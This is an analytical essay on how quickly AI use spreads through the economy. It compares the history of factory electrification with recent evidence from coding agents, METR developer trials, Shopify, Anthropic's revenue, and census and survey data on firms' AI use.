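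*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains the delay by describing how power moved through a factory. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned metal shafts along the ceiling of every floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

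Owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Other factories adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 such motors. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost.

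The larger gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, run cranes where the shafts had been, and repair one machine without stopping the others. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Enthusiasts at technical meetings probably overstated the typical gain, but even a 5% increase would have been worth far more than the coal.

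Unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, became the most common arrangement only around the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that owners had little reason to scrap factories that still worked. New factories could be single-storey buildings laid out for electricity from the start, and high investment in the 1920s produced many of them. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1 percentage point a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it, but between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than 5 points. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few isolated inventions cannot explain the change.

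David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and higher wages. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to get more from each worker. David and Wright also find that industries that electrified more got more output from their capital. This supports a role for electric motors, although industries that built many new factories for other reasons would show the same pattern.

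As with electric cars, the length of the delay depends on the starting date. The surge came almost 40 years after Edison's first sales and about 20 years after Crocker's summary. But in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to unit drive, and the price of power from utilities fell substantially only after 1914 to 1917. The surge followed within about five years of that drop. Electrification is therefore weak evidence that use of a finished technology lags for decades. It is much better evidence that the largest gains come from changing the work around a technology, and that old equipment can delay this change.

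### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a related pattern in their 2021 article "The Productivity J-Curve". Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and redesign the work around a new technology, so output falls to 90. The new process then lets all 100 employees produce 110 units a year. Measured productivity falls by 10%, then rises by 22% in the third year, so a graph of it looks roughly like a J.

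The dip comes partly from the accounting. The ten employees were building something valuable, but official statistics rarely count a better way of working as output. If the statistics had counted it at cost, productivity would have stayed at 100. The later leap is misleading too, because the statistics leave out the two years of investment behind it and attribute all the extra output to efficiency. The article estimates that, with such hidden investment included, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

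A sudden rise in measured productivity could therefore be the delayed return on years of reorganisation, even if the technology has not been improving any faster recently. The dip is harder to interpret, because a firm that has invested wisely in AI and one that has wasted its money look the same until the returns arrive. Weak productivity figures therefore do not show that a boom is coming.

### When one weak step limits the rest

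Both the factories and the J-curve involve work whose parts depend on one another. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, assumes that a product's quality is the qualities of all its steps multiplied together.

Suppose a product needs ten steps, nine done at 95% quality and one at 50%. If the qualities multiply, the result is worth 32% of the maximum. Raising the nine good steps to 99% brings it to 46%, while raising only the weak step to 95% brings it to 60%. As long as the weak step stays at 50%, the result can't exceed 50%, however much the other steps improve. An AI system may therefore become excellent at most of a job and still add little value.

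Automating some steps can also improve the others, because it frees the worker's time. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this effect. In a simple version, a worker has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it, and the two are multiplied to get the quality of the result. Splitting the day evenly gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. If a machine does one task at only 40% quality, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and the result rises to 40%. The machine is worth using even though it does its task worse than the worker did. Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating several tasks may be worthwhile only if they are automated together, so use can rise in sudden steps while the machines improve smoothly.

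### When neighbouring steps can be handed over together

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows how a similar jump can come from the effort of checking. A person has to check the result when an AI system does a single step. If the system does several steps in a row (a "chain", in the paper's terms), the person checks only the last result and asks for another attempt if something is wrong.

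In one of their examples, a person needs 6 minutes for a hard step and 8 for an easy one that follows it. Prompting the AI and checking the easy step takes 4 minutes per attempt. AI quality, *α*, runs from 0 to 1. The AI succeeds at the easy step with probability *α* and at the hard one with probability *α*¹¹, so at a quality of 0.9 it gets the easy step right 90% of the time and the hard one 31% of the time. The main options cost

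- 6 + 8 = 14 minutes if the person does both steps,
- 6 + 4/*α* minutes if the AI does the easy step,
- 4/*α*¹² minutes if the AI does both and the person checks once.

| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Human time, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or lower | Person does both steps | 14.0 |
| 0.7 | AI does the easy step | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both, with one check | 7.4 |
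| 1.0 | AI does both, with one check | 4.0 |

Raising quality from 0.5 to 0.9 saves 3.6 minutes, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 saves another 6.4. The firm switches to the chain at a quality of about 0.92. At that point the two arrangements take the same amount of human time, so human time does not jump, but each further improvement in the AI saves almost 29 times as much as it did just before. The AI goes from doing one step to doing two as soon as the firm switches.

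Demirer and colleagues present this as a possible basis for the J-curve. It can explain the slow start and the later surge, but not the dip, because human time in the model never rises as the AI improves.

The order of the steps also matters. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If they alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the AI does both and the job takes about 24 minutes. Giving the AI a step that people do better can also save time if the steps around it are done by AI. In a three-step example, assigning each step to whoever does it in less time takes 35.4 minutes, while giving all three to the AI takes 15.6, because the person no longer has to stop and do or check the steps in between.

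The model's weakest assumption is that checking the final result reveals every earlier mistake. At a quality of 0.95, the AI gets both steps in the table right on 54% of attempts. If the person missed half of the failures, 30% of the results they accepted would be wrong. A reader can easily miss that a polished report rests on the wrong data. Chains should therefore work best where an earlier mistake makes the final result fail visibly, as it often does in software.

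Real use of AI fits the model in some respects. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which tasks AI could do with Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. They took the order of steps partly from business processes that practitioners had documented and partly from a language model. AI did steps in unbroken runs more often than chance would produce. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did, and it did less of the work in jobs whose AI-suitable steps lay far apart. But neighbouring steps might also go to AI together because the same software handles them. The data compare jobs with one another, so they cannot show a job suddenly changing when AI passes a threshold.

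*Workflows and Automation* makes a similar prediction even if checking AI's work takes no effort. People often get better at one task by doing a related one. If AI can do only some of a group of related tasks, workers may keep doing those tasks themselves to stay good at the rest, so output hardly rises. Once AI can do the whole group, workers no longer need the practice and have no reason to avoid using it.

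These theories make a sudden change plausible within a single job or firm, but the timing would differ between jobs because the weak step and the order of work vary.

### The cost of human checking

The time it takes to check AI's work also limits how much a person can gain from it. If a job takes 60 minutes by hand and 15 minutes to check, even a perfect and free AI system can at most quadruple the person's output. If one 15-minute check could cover a chain of four such jobs, the limit would rise to sixteen times the output by hand.

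*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy on this limit. The cost of doing a task with AI falls as computing power and data grow. The cost of checking the work depends on an expert's time and on how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code does not compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. AI is safe and profitable to use only where it costs less than a worker and someone can afford to check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu say this explains why early use concentrated on chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds.

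Their formula counts the expert's wage for the whole wait, on the grounds that the expert remains responsible for the outcome. This seems to overstate the cost for an investor who makes other deals in the meantime. The theory also includes no estimate of how many tasks are too expensive to check. Its general point still holds, because better models make answers cheaper much faster than they make people quicker at judging them.

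Expensive checking might not slow adoption, though. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push many firms into using AI without proper checks, because a firm gets the savings immediately while other people may bear much of the later harm. They also warn that if AI takes over junior work, fewer people will gain the experience needed to check its output. So a rapid rise in use could mean either that systems have become reliable or that firms have stopped checking them carefully.

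### "AI as Normal Technology"

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of electricity to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from slower changes in the habits of people and organisations. A sudden breakthrough in methods may not speed up the other two.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives several reasons for the delay. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, users and regulators demand evidence that takes time to collect. Companies have to learn by trial and error which uses are profitable, and can learn only as fast as their operations allow. High test scores are also a poor guide to performance at work. For example, the health-software company Epic made a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in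 the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

In a follow-up guide that September, Kapoor and Narayanan explained why AI nevertheless seems to spread so quickly. A company can now give a new feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people still change their habits gradually. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 reliability study with Rabanser adds support for a lag, since it found that reliability had improved more slowly than accuracy.

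The sepsis program is a weak example of use lagging after a tool works, because it did not work well on the hospitals' patients. Hospitals had good reason to distrust it, and a better program might have removed much of the resistance. The argument is stronger where a system works but a firm still can't use it, for example because the firm's records are on paper or the law requires a human signature.

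### A worker who needs no new factory

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects companies to need less reorganisation as AI improves. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company, reads its documents, uses its software and completes projects as a human colleague would. Fitting weaker systems into a business takes a lot of tedious work, but a drop-in worker would need little because companies already know how to work with remote staff.

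Aschenbrenner thinks this could cause a jump in economic value, which he has compared to a sonic boom. The jump would be larger if weaker systems had spread slowly before the drop-in worker arrived. Suppose today's systems could do 30% of a firm's office work after three years of reorganisation, and a drop-in worker could do 70% after three months. If the drop-in worker arrives in two years, the share of work done by AI goes from almost nothing to 70% within a few months. If it arrives in five years, AI already does 30% of the work, so the jump is smaller.

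A factory could electrify by replacing its steam engine with a large electric motor and leaving everything else as it was. This drop-in replacement was easy to install but saved very little. Devine estimates that driving the machines made up less than a tenth of production costs, and probably nearer a twentieth, whereas wages are a far larger share of costs in most offices. A cheap replacement for a worker could therefore be worthwhile without any redesign.

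Comparing AI to a new employee leaves out some of what makes employees easy to use. A manager can hold a person responsible, and existing law determines who is liable when that person makes a mistake. Companies also give new staff more access and authority as they prove themselves, which takes months. AI has an advantage here, because one careful trial of a model gives information about every copy. But its failures are also more dangerous, since every copy may share the same weakness.

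### Whether slow diffusion is a sign of missing capability

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in two 2025 essays that people blame slow organisations for problems caused by AI's own limits. He had spent many hours trying to use language models to help produce his podcast. They handled short writing tasks passably, but did not learn from his corrections over weeks, as a human assistant would. In his view, an AI that matched a human worker would spread very quickly, because it could read all of a company's files within minutes and would be less risky to hire than a stranger.

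Patel also points out that companies worldwide pay office workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, while AI companies earned only a tiny fraction of that. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because revenue depends on price as well as use. If AI did these workers' tasks for a thousandth of their wages, as Jones estimated for the questions he used to answer at Anthropic, it could do all their work and earn only a thousandth of their pay.

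Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a middle position in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He said that capability and diffusion are both growing exponentially, but that diffusion lags behind. Individual programmers and start-ups begin using a new coding tool within weeks, while a large company has to complete legal and security reviews, persuade its managers and train thousands of staff. Amodei thinks these delays are real but expects them to be much shorter than they were for earlier technologies. He cited Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing about tenfold a year. That growth shows that many customers can adopt AI quickly, but some of it may be business taken from competitors, and Amodei has a commercial interest in the forecast.

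These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Patel mostly describes work that AI could not do, while Narayanan and Kapoor partly describe what happens after it can. They disagree mainly about how long use lags once a system does the job well. The table shows what each position implies.

| Observation | Narayanan and Kapoor | Patel | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and old firms with the same model | New firms use it far more, for many years | Both use it to a similar extent | New firms lead for a year or two |
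| Use of a model that stops improving | Keeps growing for many years | Levels off soon | Grows for a year or two |
| Work already sent to outside contractors, once AI matches them | Moves to AI slowly | Moves within months | Moves quickly, with large firms behind |

Comparing new firms with older ones could exaggerate the new firms' lead if those firms choose work that suits AI. Researchers can rarely study people using the same model for years, because developers replace their models so often.

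Contract work offers the clearest test of whether firms are slow to adopt AI that works, because they would need to reorganise very little to use it. A firm that pays outsiders to translate documents or write small programs already sends them instructions and files and checks what comes back. If AI did such work as well as people in blind comparisons and firms kept paying people for years, Patel and Aschenbrenner would be wrong about how easily a capable system spreads. If firms switched to AI within months, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about jobs that are harder to separate from the rest of a company. Researchers would need to measure quality as well as spending, because a firm that keeps paying people may have turned down a system that worked or one that didn't.

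## How AI use has grown, in coding and across the economy

Coding agents are the clearest test so far of the adoption claim, that steady growth in capability can produce a sudden rise in use. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a program's files, edits them and runs tests on the result. Coding agents need little complementary investment, because a programmer can install one in minutes, check much of its work by running the code, and undo a bad change. Many programmers agree that the agents became good enough for everyday work around the end of 2025. If the adoption claim holds, use should have started rising sharply around then.

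### What programmers noticed in late 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who also led AI at Tesla, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AI agents "just don't work". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left 20% to agents, then reversed those proportions in December. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models.

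This reversal is smaller than it sounds. In October Karpathy was judging agents in general, and he complained that they had no working memory and could not reliably operate a computer. In February he was writing only about coding, and he still advised people to "watch them like a hawk" because the agents now made subtle conceptual mistakes instead of simple syntax errors. In the break-even formula, reliability had risen, but the average failure may have become more harmful because a subtle mistake is easier to miss. Karpathy added that the main benefit was that he could take on projects he would not have bothered with before. A programmer can therefore use agents much more without finishing existing work any faster.

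Simon Willison judged coding agents roughly by whether they saved more time than he spent correcting them. Anthropic had offered its coding agent, Claude Code, since February 2025, but in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls correcting it so often that it did not clearly save time. That changed when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, because the new model usually got everyday problems right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models brought a similar improvement to its agent, Codex. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) describes both releases as incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line". The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, with no acceleration when these models came out.

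Not all the other programmers' accounts are independent of Willison's. *November Inflection* (2026), on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, also picks November, but it quotes a note Willison wrote in January 2026. Both the article and the note date GPT-5.2 to November, while Willison's later accounts name GPT-5.1.

The December holidays may also have helped by giving programmers time to try the new tools. Willison remembers many of them doing so and being ready to use the tools for real work by January. Some might have been impressed by an older model if they had had a free week to learn it.

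Willison has since named two more turning points, each for a different kind of task. In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 could solve most problems if he gave it a goal and the right tools. That autumn, several models became good at 3D modelling and games.

### METR's trials with developers

Programmers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

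The trial tested AI where it had to clear a high threshold to be useful, because experts working on their own code can do the work quickly without help. It does not show that AI slowed programmers down in general. But the gap of almost 40 percentage points between the effect programmers believed AI had and the measured effect is a good reason not to rely on testimony about December 2025 without data on use.

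METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. At that rate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take them about 49 minutes with it, compared with about 71 minutes in the first trial. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

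The second trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. This removed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR also paid less than before, which may explain some of the refusals. It concluded that it needed a different design. The two trials suggest that AI became more useful to these developers during 2025, but two averages are not enough to tell whether the change came gradually or in one month.

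A separate METR study shows why scores on coding benchmarks can make agents look more reliable than they are. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would not accept roughly half of the passing solutions by recent agents into the project's main code.

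If an agent passes the tests on 70% of tasks and maintainers would merge half of those solutions, its success rate is 35%. In the earlier example of a 60-minute job, a user who catches every failure still saves six minutes a task, but one who misses half of them loses almost three hours. Counting only the solutions maintainers would merge is a harsh standard, because the agents couldn't revise their work in response to a maintainer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. A rejected change that needs ten minutes of editing may still save time.

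### Faster growth at Shopify

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has published unusually detailed figures on its use of AI. In Latent Space's *Shopify's AI Phase Transition*, an interview from April 2026, its chief technology officer, Mikhail Parakhin, said that nearly everyone at the company used at least one AI tool every day. MBI Deep Dives' *The Era of Tokenmaxxing*, an investor newsletter, puts the share at only about half in early 2026, based on the same chart. Parakhin also said that small improvements in the models had added up to a "phase transition" in December 2025. This is almost exactly the claim that adoption rises sharply once systems become reliable enough to use.

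Another chart showed how many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) Shopify's staff used. The interviewer saw almost no growth in 2025 compared with 2026. Parakhin replied that use grew exponentially in both periods, but at different rates. He said the slope changed even on a logarithmic scale, so the acceleration was real.

The number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted, also grew faster. Its growth rate rose from 10% a month, which doubles the number every 7.3 months, to 30% a month, which doubles it every 2.6 months.

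Shopify's management had pushed employees hard to use AI. In an April 2025 memo quoted by Willison (2025), chief executive Tobias Lütke announced that performance reviews would include questions about AI use. According to MBI Deep Dives, the company has encouraged heavy token use since mid-2025 and now pays for unlimited tokens. Policies that began in the spring or summer cannot alone explain why growth changed pace in December, but they probably made employees quicker to respond to better models. Shopify is therefore likely to show a sharper change than most companies.

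The increase was also uneven, with token use growing fastest among the heaviest users. Parakhin found this slightly worrying and remarked that if the gap kept widening, one person would eventually use all the tokens. Almost everyone uses AI daily, but we can infer little from that about how much work the typical employee hands over.

The number of finished products did not grow as much as the amount of code. Parakhin thinks good models write code with fewer bugs than the average person does, but they write so much more of it that more bugs can reach customers. If AI halves the bugs per change and triples the number of changes, total bugs rise by half. Shopify's tests also failed more often, which delayed releases. As code became easier to produce, checking it became the weak step, and Parakhin now wants to spend more on having expensive models review code than on generating it.

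### Anthropic's revenue before and after December 2025

Anthropic's revenue figures cover a longer period that runs through the date in question. The company had revenue of $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an article on its share-offering prospectus. Of this, $787 million came in the second quarter (Fortune, 2026). Sacra, an investment-research company, gives totals that can be used to calculate revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025.

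| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | about $0.4 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | about 100% |
| Q3 2025 | about $1.4 billion | about 75% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | about 50% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Revenue growth slowed throughout 2025, rose sharply for two quarters, and then fell back to roughly its late-2025 rate. If revenue had kept growing by 50% a quarter after the end of 2025, it would have reached $6.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than half the actual figure. So far this looks more like a one-time jump in revenue than a lasting increase in its growth rate.

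The jump looks much smaller against a longer baseline. In February 2026 Anthropic said its revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Tenfold growth a year is 78% a quarter. At that pace, $0.4 billion in early 2025 would become about $12.6 billion by the third quarter of 2026, and the actual $17 billion is at most about two months ahead of that trend. The figures are therefore consistent with the pre-2025 exponential trend continuing after a slow autumn.

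Both descriptions are accurate, but the shorter baseline is a better test of what happened in December. Very fast growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, and Anthropic's had been slowing for three quarters, so at the end of 2025 there was little reason to expect the rate to nearly triple. The longer baseline is useful mainly as a reason not to assume that growth will continue at the rate seen in the first half of 2026.

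Anthropic's run rate, roughly its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, gives a closer date for the burst. Company announcements collected by Willison (2026) put it at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February, $30 billion on 6 April and $47 billion in May. The run rate grew by about 37% a month up to 12 February and 55% a month from then until 6 April. It reportedly passed $65 billion in the summer (Axios, 2026), and Sacra estimates that it reached $80 billion at the end of October. On these figures, growth from July to October was only about 7% a month, equivalent to 2.3-fold a year.

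The fastest growth came two to four months after Opus 4.5. This fits Willison's memory of people experimenting in December and starting real work in January, with companies buying access after that. But Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in February and announced Mythos, a model much better at hacking, in April, so the second quarter's growth cannot all be attributed to Opus 4.5.

### Did price, marketing or new products cause the burst?

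Lower prices are a serious alternative explanation for the start of this growth. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it also cut the price of its top model by two-thirds, from $15 to $5 per million input tokens and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens. The release therefore lowered the reliability the model needed to be worth using and made the model more likely to reach it. Revenue figures cannot separate the two effects, but programmers like Willison say the change was in how often the model was right.

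Price cuts explain little of the later slowdown in growth. Anthropic estimates that they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adding that back raises third-quarter growth only from 47% to 52%, still far below the earlier 144%. A shortage of computing power may have contributed, since the company bought expensive capacity on short contracts.

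Marketing is a weaker explanation for the growth. Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl in February 2026, promising to keep Claude free of ads. The message was aimed at consumers, but 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of the year came from usage-based charges and 21% from subscriptions.

Claude Code became generally available in May 2025 and passed $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now*. By February 2026 it had passed $2.5 billion, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. It added about $1.5 billion after November, while Anthropic's total run rate rose by $5 billion between the end of December and mid-February. Claude Code therefore accounts for at most about a third of that rise. Coding as a whole accounts for more, because other companies that make coding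 tools also pay to use Claude, but the amount cannot be calculated from these figures.

Revenue also includes wasted spending. Willison repeats an anonymous consultant's story, first published by Axios, of a client that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no limits for its employees. Anthropic estimates that another 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its rules. Neither is large enough to explain an eightfold rise in quarterly revenue between late 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

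The evidence on coding supports the adoption claim fairly well. Programmers described a threshold, and both Shopify's use and Anthropic's revenue grew faster soon afterwards, without a matching acceleration in Epoch AI's index. The largest remaining doubt is what caused the faster growth, because better models, a lower price and more time to experiment arrived within about a month of one another.

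### Four counts of firms that use AI

Figures for AI use across the economy vary so much that they can seem contradictory. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, payment data from the expense-management company Ramp and a survey by the US Census Bureau. The table adds a survey of executives from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

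| Source | Share of firms using AI | Period | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | nearly 90% | May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one part of the organisation |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 | Any current use, reported by a senior executive |
| Ramp | 55.9% | September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month |
| Census Bureau | 19.8% | Period ending 3 May 2026 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks |

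Much of the gap comes from which organisations each source counts. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The Census Bureau's headline figure gives every firm equal weight, and most American firms are tiny. Ramp's customers are businesses that chose its software, so they may be keener on technology than most. The figures also come from different months, and treating them as a time series would show changes that never happened.

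### The Census Bureau changed its question in the wrong month

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million, and each business answers once every twelve weeks. The share of businesses that had used AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

That jump came from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". From 17 November, it asked about use in any business function, including writing emails and advertisements. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 a week later, so a chart that doesn't mark the new wording makes AI use appear to almost double just as coding agents began to work.

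Growth rates before and after the change in the survey's wording can still be compared, with caution. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the survey's figures by firm size. About 5% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in late 2023, and 12 to 13% did in September 2025, so the odds that such a firm used AI rose about 1.7-fold a year. Under the new wording, the share rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October, and the odds grew at a rate of roughly twofold a year. The second rate is slightly higher, but rounding or the broader question could easily explain a difference this small.

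Short-term changes in the series can also be misleading. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI use by large firms falling from about 14% in July to 12% in August. Whether or not that dip was real, large firms' use rose throughout 2026.

The data may soon have another break. Since 19 October 2026, because of a presidential order, the Bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining that this was formerly called AI. A manager who uses a chatbot to write letters might hesitate to say that the business uses super intelligence.

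Even a perfect Census series would barely reflect the use of coding agents. Only 13% of firms that use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, use it for coding. About 18% of firms use any AI, so at most about one firm in 40 uses generative AI for coding. Those firms could all have increased their use tenfold in January 2026 without changing the share of firms that use AI, because they already counted as users.

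### Steady spread and a sharp rise in spending

Ramp's data show no sudden change in business use of AI in November 2025. Ramp counts a business as a user in any month when it pays for an AI product, and its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes a jump in use in the months after ChatGPT's launch and a steady rise since then. The overall share of businesses using AI has not surged as Anthropic's revenue has.

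The share of businesses paying OpenAI levelled off late in 2025, while Anthropic's share rose sharply in early 2026 and overtook it. Many of Anthropic's new customers were presumably already paying another provider. A firm that already paid for ChatGPT and added Claude would raise Anthropic's share but not the overall share of businesses paying for AI. Neither share would change if the firm then spent ten times as much on Claude.

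Anthropic's accounts suggest that most of its revenue growth came from existing customers. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that these customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. By comparison, total revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times its level a year before.

Most of the spending also came from a small number of customers. About 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each over the year to September 2026, and averaged around $2.2 million. The other 40 million or so paid about $230 each. A few thousand organisations with many programmers could therefore produce most of the burst while millions of ordinary users changed little.

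These figures fit the threshold model better if adoption is measured by how heavily people use AI rather than by how many firms use it. Before December 2025, most businesses with many programmers had probably bought some AI tool that was good enough for short questions. Agents then became good enough to be given whole tasks, which is a much higher threshold. The thresholds for programming may be close together, because programmers use similar tools and check their work in similar ways. The wider economy includes many kinds of work, and Ramp's total has kept rising without a visible jump.

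Ramp's index misses free tools, AI features inside other software, and anything an employee buys outside Ramp's system. It also counts a business that pays for one unused subscription the same as one that runs agents all day. The index is good evidence against a sudden rise in the number of paying firms, but it cannot rule out a sudden rise in free use or in hours of use.

The UK government has tried to measure both how many firms use AI and how deeply they use it. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026, followed by 50 longer interviews. It covers the share of staff who use AI, how often they use it, what the business spends and what has happened to its costs. An earlier round took place in early 2025, so the two rounds fall before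 and after the change in coding agents. Two rounds can show how much use grew between them, but at least three are needed to show whether growth sped up. Anthropic's run rate also more than tripled during the 2026 telephone interviews, so the first and last businesses were describing quite different markets.

### Light use and small effects on output

AI can be widely used and still do very little work. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI in a typical week, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what an executive achieved in that time, output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%.

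About 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's labour productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. Executives can easily overlook a gain of 1 or 2%, so these answers don't rule out a small effect, but they make a large one unlikely in most firms.

The survey's timing matters more, because it describes business almost entirely before coding agents became reliable and before Anthropic's revenue began rising sharply. Executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, and the questions covered the previous three years. They expected more from the next three years, with productivity rising by a total of 1.4% on average and 2.25% in the United States. Spread evenly, even the American figure is only about 0.75% a year, which is far from a sudden transformation. But executives are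 not programmers, and few had much experience with the new agents when they answered.

In McKinsey's later survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some positive effect on operating profit. This may reflect improvement since January, but McKinsey's respondents work for larger organisations and answered a different question. The effect they reported could also be very small.

The Census Bureau also asked firms about AI's effects between November 2025 and February 2026. Of all firms, 95.7% reported that AI had not changed their total employment, 2.3% that AI had increased it and 2.0% that AI had reduced it. Two years earlier, 94.6% had reported no change. Tabarrok notes that weighting firms by their number of employees gives essentially the same result, so the overall figures do not obscure a large effect at big firms.

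One reason may be that few firms using AI had reorganised their work. According to Tabarrok, 64% of them had changed nothing about the business to use it. About 15% had trained existing staff, another 15% had built new ways of working, and just over 1% had hired someone with AI skills. The most common use of generative AI was writing or editing documents and emails, which 85% of its users mentioned.

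About a tenth of firms using AI said it had taken over tasks an employee used to do. Among those firms, the share reporting that AI had taken over a large number of tasks tripled in two years, from 2.4% to 7.1%. Since about a fifth of all American firms used AI, the 7.1% represents only about one American firm in 700.

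## How wider use could speed up capability progress

According to the feedback claim, wider use speeds up later capability progress through revenue, data or the automation of AI research. A feedback loop can run for years without accelerating progress, because steady growth in money or effort may only sustain the same exponential rate.

### Revenue buys computing power

An AI company that earns more can rent or buy more chips, train larger models and sell them to more customers. By late August 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to press figures collected in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is about ten years of its revenue at the rate Sacra estimates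 for the end of October.

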